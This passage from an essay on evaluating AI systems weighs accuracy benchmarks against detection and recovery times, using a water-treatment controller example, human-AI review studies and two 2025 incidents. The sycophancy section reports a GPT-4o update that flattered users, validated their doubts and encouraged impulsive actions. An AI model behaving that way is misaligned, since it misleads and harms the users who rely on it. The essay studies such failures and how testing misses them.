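A makes a quarter as many mistakes as B but costs about ten times as much. B would cost as much as A only if it started more than 400 overdoses a year, which would lower its accuracy to 99.96%.

A typical benchmark wouldn't even show which controller is more accurate. On 1,000 tasks that resemble the plant's ordinary decisions, there is a 95% chance that both would score 100%.

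Counting one wrong decision per overdose may seem too generous to A, since a 20-minute overdose involves dozens. If we count them all, the two controllers tie. A's 10 overdoses last 24 minutes on average and B's 40 last 6 minutes, so each controller overdoses the water for about 240 minutes a year and is right 99.95% of the time. A still costs ten times as much, because most of B's 240 minutes fall within 12 minutes of the start of an overdose, before the water becomes unsafe.

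### What would reverse the result

B's handling times may be short because its alarm is very sensitive. If each needless shutdown costs $4,000, as in the earlier example, B would lose its advantage by having about 140 more of them a year than A, or fewer than three more a week.

A would also be the better choice if most of the harm came at the start of an overdose. If every overdose immediately ruined some equipment, and the damage cost more than about $19,000 each time, B's 30 extra overdoses would outweigh its faster handling. If all the harm came at the start, handling time wouldn't matter and B would cost four times as much as A. A fixed cost for passing the 12-minute limit, such as the cost of warning the town, would favor B, since A passes the limit about eight times a year and B about three.

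The annual cost also depends on the spread of the handling times. If B's σ were 1.2 instead of 0.6, its median would still be 5 minutes, but it would cost about $840,000 a year, more than A. A σ of 1.2 is plausible, because the company data in *Measuring Incident Duration* had a σ of 1.25. A supplier who quoted only B's accuracy and median handling time would therefore leave out the spread, which could determine whether B costs less than A.

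Finally, the drifting sensor would cost the plant $1.74 million a year with either controller, more than the two figures in the table combined. The drift wouldn't affect either controller's accuracy score if the benchmark supplied the readings, because both controllers calculate the right dose for the reading they receive.

### A person and an AI that look for the same hazards

For supervised systems, evaluators must also decide whose accuracy to measure. LabSafety Bench tests how well AI models recognize dangers in scientific laboratories. According to *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026), its creators concluded that current models are unsafe to deploy because none identified more than 70% of hazards correctly. Radpour objects that this conclusion treats the AI as if it worked alone, when it could serve as a second check on a person who also makes mistakes.

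Suppose a person misses 20% of hazards and an AI misses 30%. If their errors are independent, the AI also misses 30% of the hazards that the person misses, so together they miss

0.20 × 0.30 = 6%.

An AI that only just reaches the threshold would then prevent more than two-thirds of the person's misses. Radpour also considers a tired person on a night shift who misses half of all hazards. With the same AI, the pair would miss 15% of hazards.

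The result depends heavily on whether the errors are independent.

| Share of the person's misses that the AI also misses | Hazards that both miss |
|---|---|
| 30% (independent errors) | 6% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 100% (the errors coincide fully) | 20% |

In the last row the AI adds nothing, although its own accuracy is still 70%. Radpour acknowledges that correlated errors are the most dangerous case, but expects them to be rare when the AI only advises, because a model doesn't get tired or used to a danger. That is a good reason to expect the person and the AI to have different lapses of attention, but it doesn't apply to hazards that are hard for anyone to spot, or when both work from the same faulty information. At the water plant, the drifting sensor would mislead both the operator and an AI that read the same screen.

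Errors can also become correlated because the person sees the AI's answer. In the nursing experiment reported by Ohio State University, neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better in every case, so they could have corrected each other. But when the display showed the algorithm's prediction as a solid red bar, participants tended to follow it, and notes pointing to the relevant patient data made little difference. The pair can therefore do worse than the person alone, which isn't possible in Radpour's calculation.

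Radpour also treats false alarms as a minor nuisance compared with missed hazards. This may be true of one false alarm, but the intensive care nurses who received hundreds of alarms a day ignored some of them. People may gradually pay less attention to an AI that gives many false warnings, and the 6% figure depends on that attention.

Measuring people and AI together gives better evidence. Radpour cites a study in which doctors' diagnostic errors fell from 22% to 12% when they had AI support. This 45% reduction already includes the effects of any correlated errors and ignored advice. Radpour concludes that a score below 70% doesn't by itself make an AI useless as a second check. That seems right, but such a score isn't enough to show that the AI is useful either. LabSafety Bench also raises particular concern about AI that designs or runs experiments, which can create hazards as well as overlook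 them.

Like the benchmark, this argument leaves out time. If half of the AI's correct warnings come too late to act on, it catches only 35% of hazards in time. If the pair's errors are independent, together they fail to catch 13% of hazards in time, more than twice the 6% calculated from accuracy alone.

### Measuring what people do with an AI's advice

Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, proposes measures for a person and an AI working together. Lee points out that accuracy does not distinguish errors that people notice and correct from errors that go unnoticed and affect later decisions. The measures use a log of the person's first answer, the AI's answer, the person's final answer and the correct answer.

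For example, suppose there are 100 hazards. The person first finds 80 of them, and the AI finds 14 of the other 20. The person accepts 7 of those 14 suggestions but drops 4 of the original 80 hazards because the AI didn't mention them.

| Measure | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Error recovery | Wrong at first, right after seeing the AI's answer | 7% |
| Error amplification | Right at first, wrong after seeing the AI's answer | 4% |
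| Team accuracy | Right in the end | 83% |
| Oracle accuracy | The person's first answer or the AI's answer was right | 94% |
| Regret | Oracle accuracy minus team accuracy | 11% |

Radpour's 94% is the oracle accuracy, which Lee treats as an upper limit rather than a target. Here, the AI improves the person's result by 3 of a possible 14 percentage points. A better model might not help much, since most of the possible improvement depends on how the person uses the advice.

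Lee's "error recovery" is a share of cases, not a recovery time. Lee's framework also counts near misses, which are high-risk cases where the AI was wrong but the final decision was right. Other measures count how often people reverse a decision that the AI influenced, or refer a case to someone else.

One of Lee's measures, "intervention latency", is the average time from the AI's output until the person confirms or overrides it. It covers only part of the handling time because an override doesn't always stop the harm at once. The average can also hide slow corrections. If a person confirms 95 correct outputs in 5 seconds each and takes 100 seconds to override each of 5 wrong ones, the average is under 10 seconds. To assess safety, the plant would need the 100-second figure, so it should record the times for overrides of wrong outputs separately.

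Lee calls the framework a starting point that still needs testing in particular fields. Studies of what happens after an AI makes a mistake seem to be rare. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work* reviewed 13 reports that met its criteria. Only two evaluated nurses and AI in live work, and none evaluated accountability or redress after an AI-related error.

### Similar accuracy, different amounts of review

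A company may also want to know how much human checking an AI system needs. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records. In one kind of audit, the system had to determine whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and a level of confidence in it.

The researchers, mostly at the AI company Scale AI, used this procedure for each system:

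1. On half of the cases, choose a confidence threshold. The company accepts verdicts above it and sends the rest to a person.
2. Choose the threshold that needs the least review while keeping estimated reliability at least 5 percentage points above the target.
3. Keep this threshold and test it on the other half of the cases.
4. Approve the system only if the lower end of the confidence interval for its reliability still meets the target.

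Reliability here is the share of cases with a correct final result:

reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted cases + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases on its own and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To meet a reliability target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 needed it for 29.6%. Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separated its right answers from its wrong ones. We calculate from the results that about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts were correct, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

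Both systems exceeded the target with review, Sonnet 5 reaching an estimated 85.6% and GPT-5.4 an estimated 82.8%, and Sonnet 5 needed less review. But a comparison at one target can be misleading, because a system that outputs only a few confidence levels offers only a few thresholds. Chatrath and colleagues give an example in which two other systems had the same accuracy, but the one with the more informative confidence scores needed nearly twice as much review because its nearest usable threshold was much stricter than the target required. It is better to compare systems over a range of targets.

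The figures also assume that reviewers are right 90% of the time, which the researchers didn't measure. Sonnet 5 would still qualify if reviewers were right only 68% of the time, while GPT-5.4 would qualify only if they were right at least 81% of the time. If reviewers tend to agree with whatever verdict they see, even 81% could be optimistic, especially since they get the cases the system was least sure about.

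The amount of review affects how long errors last. Suppose, for illustration, that one reviewer handles the output of a system that produces 10 cases an hour, and each review takes 12 minutes on average. The queueing formula used for the water plant's operator gives a wait for review of about 44 minutes with GPT-5.4 and 17 minutes with Sonnet 5. Either delay would be acceptable in an audit of old records, but the difference could matter if the patient were still in the hospital.

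### Two failures in 2025 that the tests missed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model then used in ChatGPT, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that results on the company's test sets had generally looked good and that a small group of users had seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and trusted the positive results.

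User approval was a particularly poor safeguard because people can enjoy being flattered. OpenAI believes that using user ratings to train the update may have contributed to the problem. A trial that asked users whether they liked the result could repeat the mistake.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear to the company. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that free users had the old version back by April 29 and that paying users were due to get it later that day.

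OpenAI therefore needed about three days to recognize the failure and two more to restore the old version. Some users may have complained sooner, which would make the detection time shorter. Many software failures take longer than five days to resolve, but about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a slower failure that summer, in which three overlapping bugs made answers from its Claude models worse. One sent some requests to the wrong servers. Another occasionally inserted out-of-place characters, such as Thai or Chinese in an answer to an English question. The third could make the software drop the most likely next word when it chose what to write.

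| Failure | Onset | When the company recognized it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic GPT-4o | April 24 | April 27 | Reduced on April 27, old version back around April 29 |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | August 5 | Investigation opened in late August | September 4, with the rollout finished by September 18 |
| Out-of-place characters from Claude | August 25 | By September 2 | September 2 |
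| Claude's faulty choice of words | August 25 or 26 | By September 4 | September 4 for one model, September 12 for another |

(Anthropic gives both August 25 and August 26 for the start of the last bug.)

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback. The misrouting initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Sonnet 4. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on August 31. The same users tended to get the wrong server repeatedly, so the average understated how badly it affected them.

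A benchmark would have had little chance of detecting the misrouting in its early weeks. Suppose misrouting made a request 50 percentage points less likely to get a correct answer, an illustrative and rather extreme figure. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.4 points. On a test with 1,000 questions and a typical score of 80%, chance alone moves the result by about 1.3 points. In the worst hour, accuracy would have fallen by 8 points. Such a test could detect that drop, but only if someone ran it on the live servers during that hour.

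Anthropic says its evaluations missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that corrects its own small error can still reach the right final answer, so its score stays the same. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, making it harder to reproduce what users were seeing.

The misrouting lasted 30 days from onset until Anthropic began to deploy the fix, and 44 days until the fix reached the last customers, those using Amazon's cloud service. Anthropic's public status report, *Model output quality* (2025), marked the incident as resolved on September 17, a day before the fix reached those customers. Using that date as the end of the failure would give a duration of 43 days.

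These two cases show that after a release passes a company's own tests, the company can still need days or weeks to find a failure that users have already encountered. They don't indicate how often tests miss such failures, since companies rarely write about releases that went well.

### What accuracy does better

In response, OpenAI added sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and Anthropic developed more sensitive evaluations and a test for unexpected characters. Developers can turn a failure that users discover into a test question, which can catch the next such failure before release. Detection times alone would have shown only that the companies found the failures too slowly.

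An accuracy benchmark costs little to run and can be repeated after every update. Its results are also available before anyone relies on the system, when choosing a different one is easiest. Mishra and colleagues separate preventing failures before deployment from recovering from them afterward, and accuracy scores are most useful for prevention.

Accuracy scores are also easier to compare, because two controllers can be tested on the same 1,000 tasks. Detection and recovery times depend on the whole organization, including its staff, screens and alarms, so a supplier can't promise them for a plant it doesn't run. Suppose the plant buys controller B and then cuts its night staff, and the median handling time doubles from 5 to 10 minutes. The expected cost rises from $60,000 to about $560,000 a year, almost as much as controller A's, although B's accuracy hasn't changed. The plant should therefore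 record the date and staffing with each measured handling time, and measure it again when the staff or equipment changes.

Another advantage of benchmarks is that the people who write them already know the right answers. Unlike analysts of field records, they can therefore count every mistake, including those a supervisor would never notice. This holds only if the benchmark's answers are correct and its tasks resemble the real work.

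Accuracy also matters most when nobody could respond in time, for example when an AI agent makes a payment that can't be reversed.

Companies can also use benchmarks to shorten detection times. Anthropic plans to run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems, so the evaluations would serve as a kind of alarm. Anthropic could feed the results into a cumulative-sum procedure like the one described earlier and measure the detection delay by deliberately sending some test requests to the wrong servers.

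### One cost from both measures

The expected-cost formula needs both kinds of measurement. For one type of failure, the cost per year is

decisions × error rate × (harm at onset + cost rate × expected overrun) + cost of false alarms and monitoring.

A benchmark helps to estimate the error rate. Field records and tests with planted failures provide the handling times, which we use to calculate the expected overrun.

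For controller A, with no harm at onset and no false alarms, this gives

1,000,000 × 0.00001 × ($5,000 × 12.56) = $628,000.

By the same formula, halving A's error rate would save about $315,000 a year, while cutting its median handling time from 20 to 10 minutes would save about $490,000. Doing both would reduce the annual cost to about $70,000. If the two improvements cost the same, the plant should reduce the handling time first.

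A benchmark's error rate usually can't go into the formula unchanged. Benchmarks often contain more difficult tasks than everyday work, which makes the rate too high, and they may leave out situations that nobody thought of, which makes it too low. A test might also count harmless errors, such as a dose that is wrong by 1% but would never make the water unsafe. The plant should therefore estimate a separate error rate for each type of failure, weighting the tasks by how often they occur in real operation, and use the handling times for that type.

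The estimates don't have to be exact to support a decision. Suppose A's true number of overdoses could be from 5 to 20 a year, and B's median handling time could be from 4 to 7 minutes. A would then cost between $310,000 and $1.26 million a year, and B between $24,000 and $200,000, so B would still be cheaper. If B might also start 80 overdoses a year instead of 40, its cost could reach $400,000 and the ranges would overlap. The plant would then need a better estimate of B's error rate before choosing, for example from more benchmark tasks.
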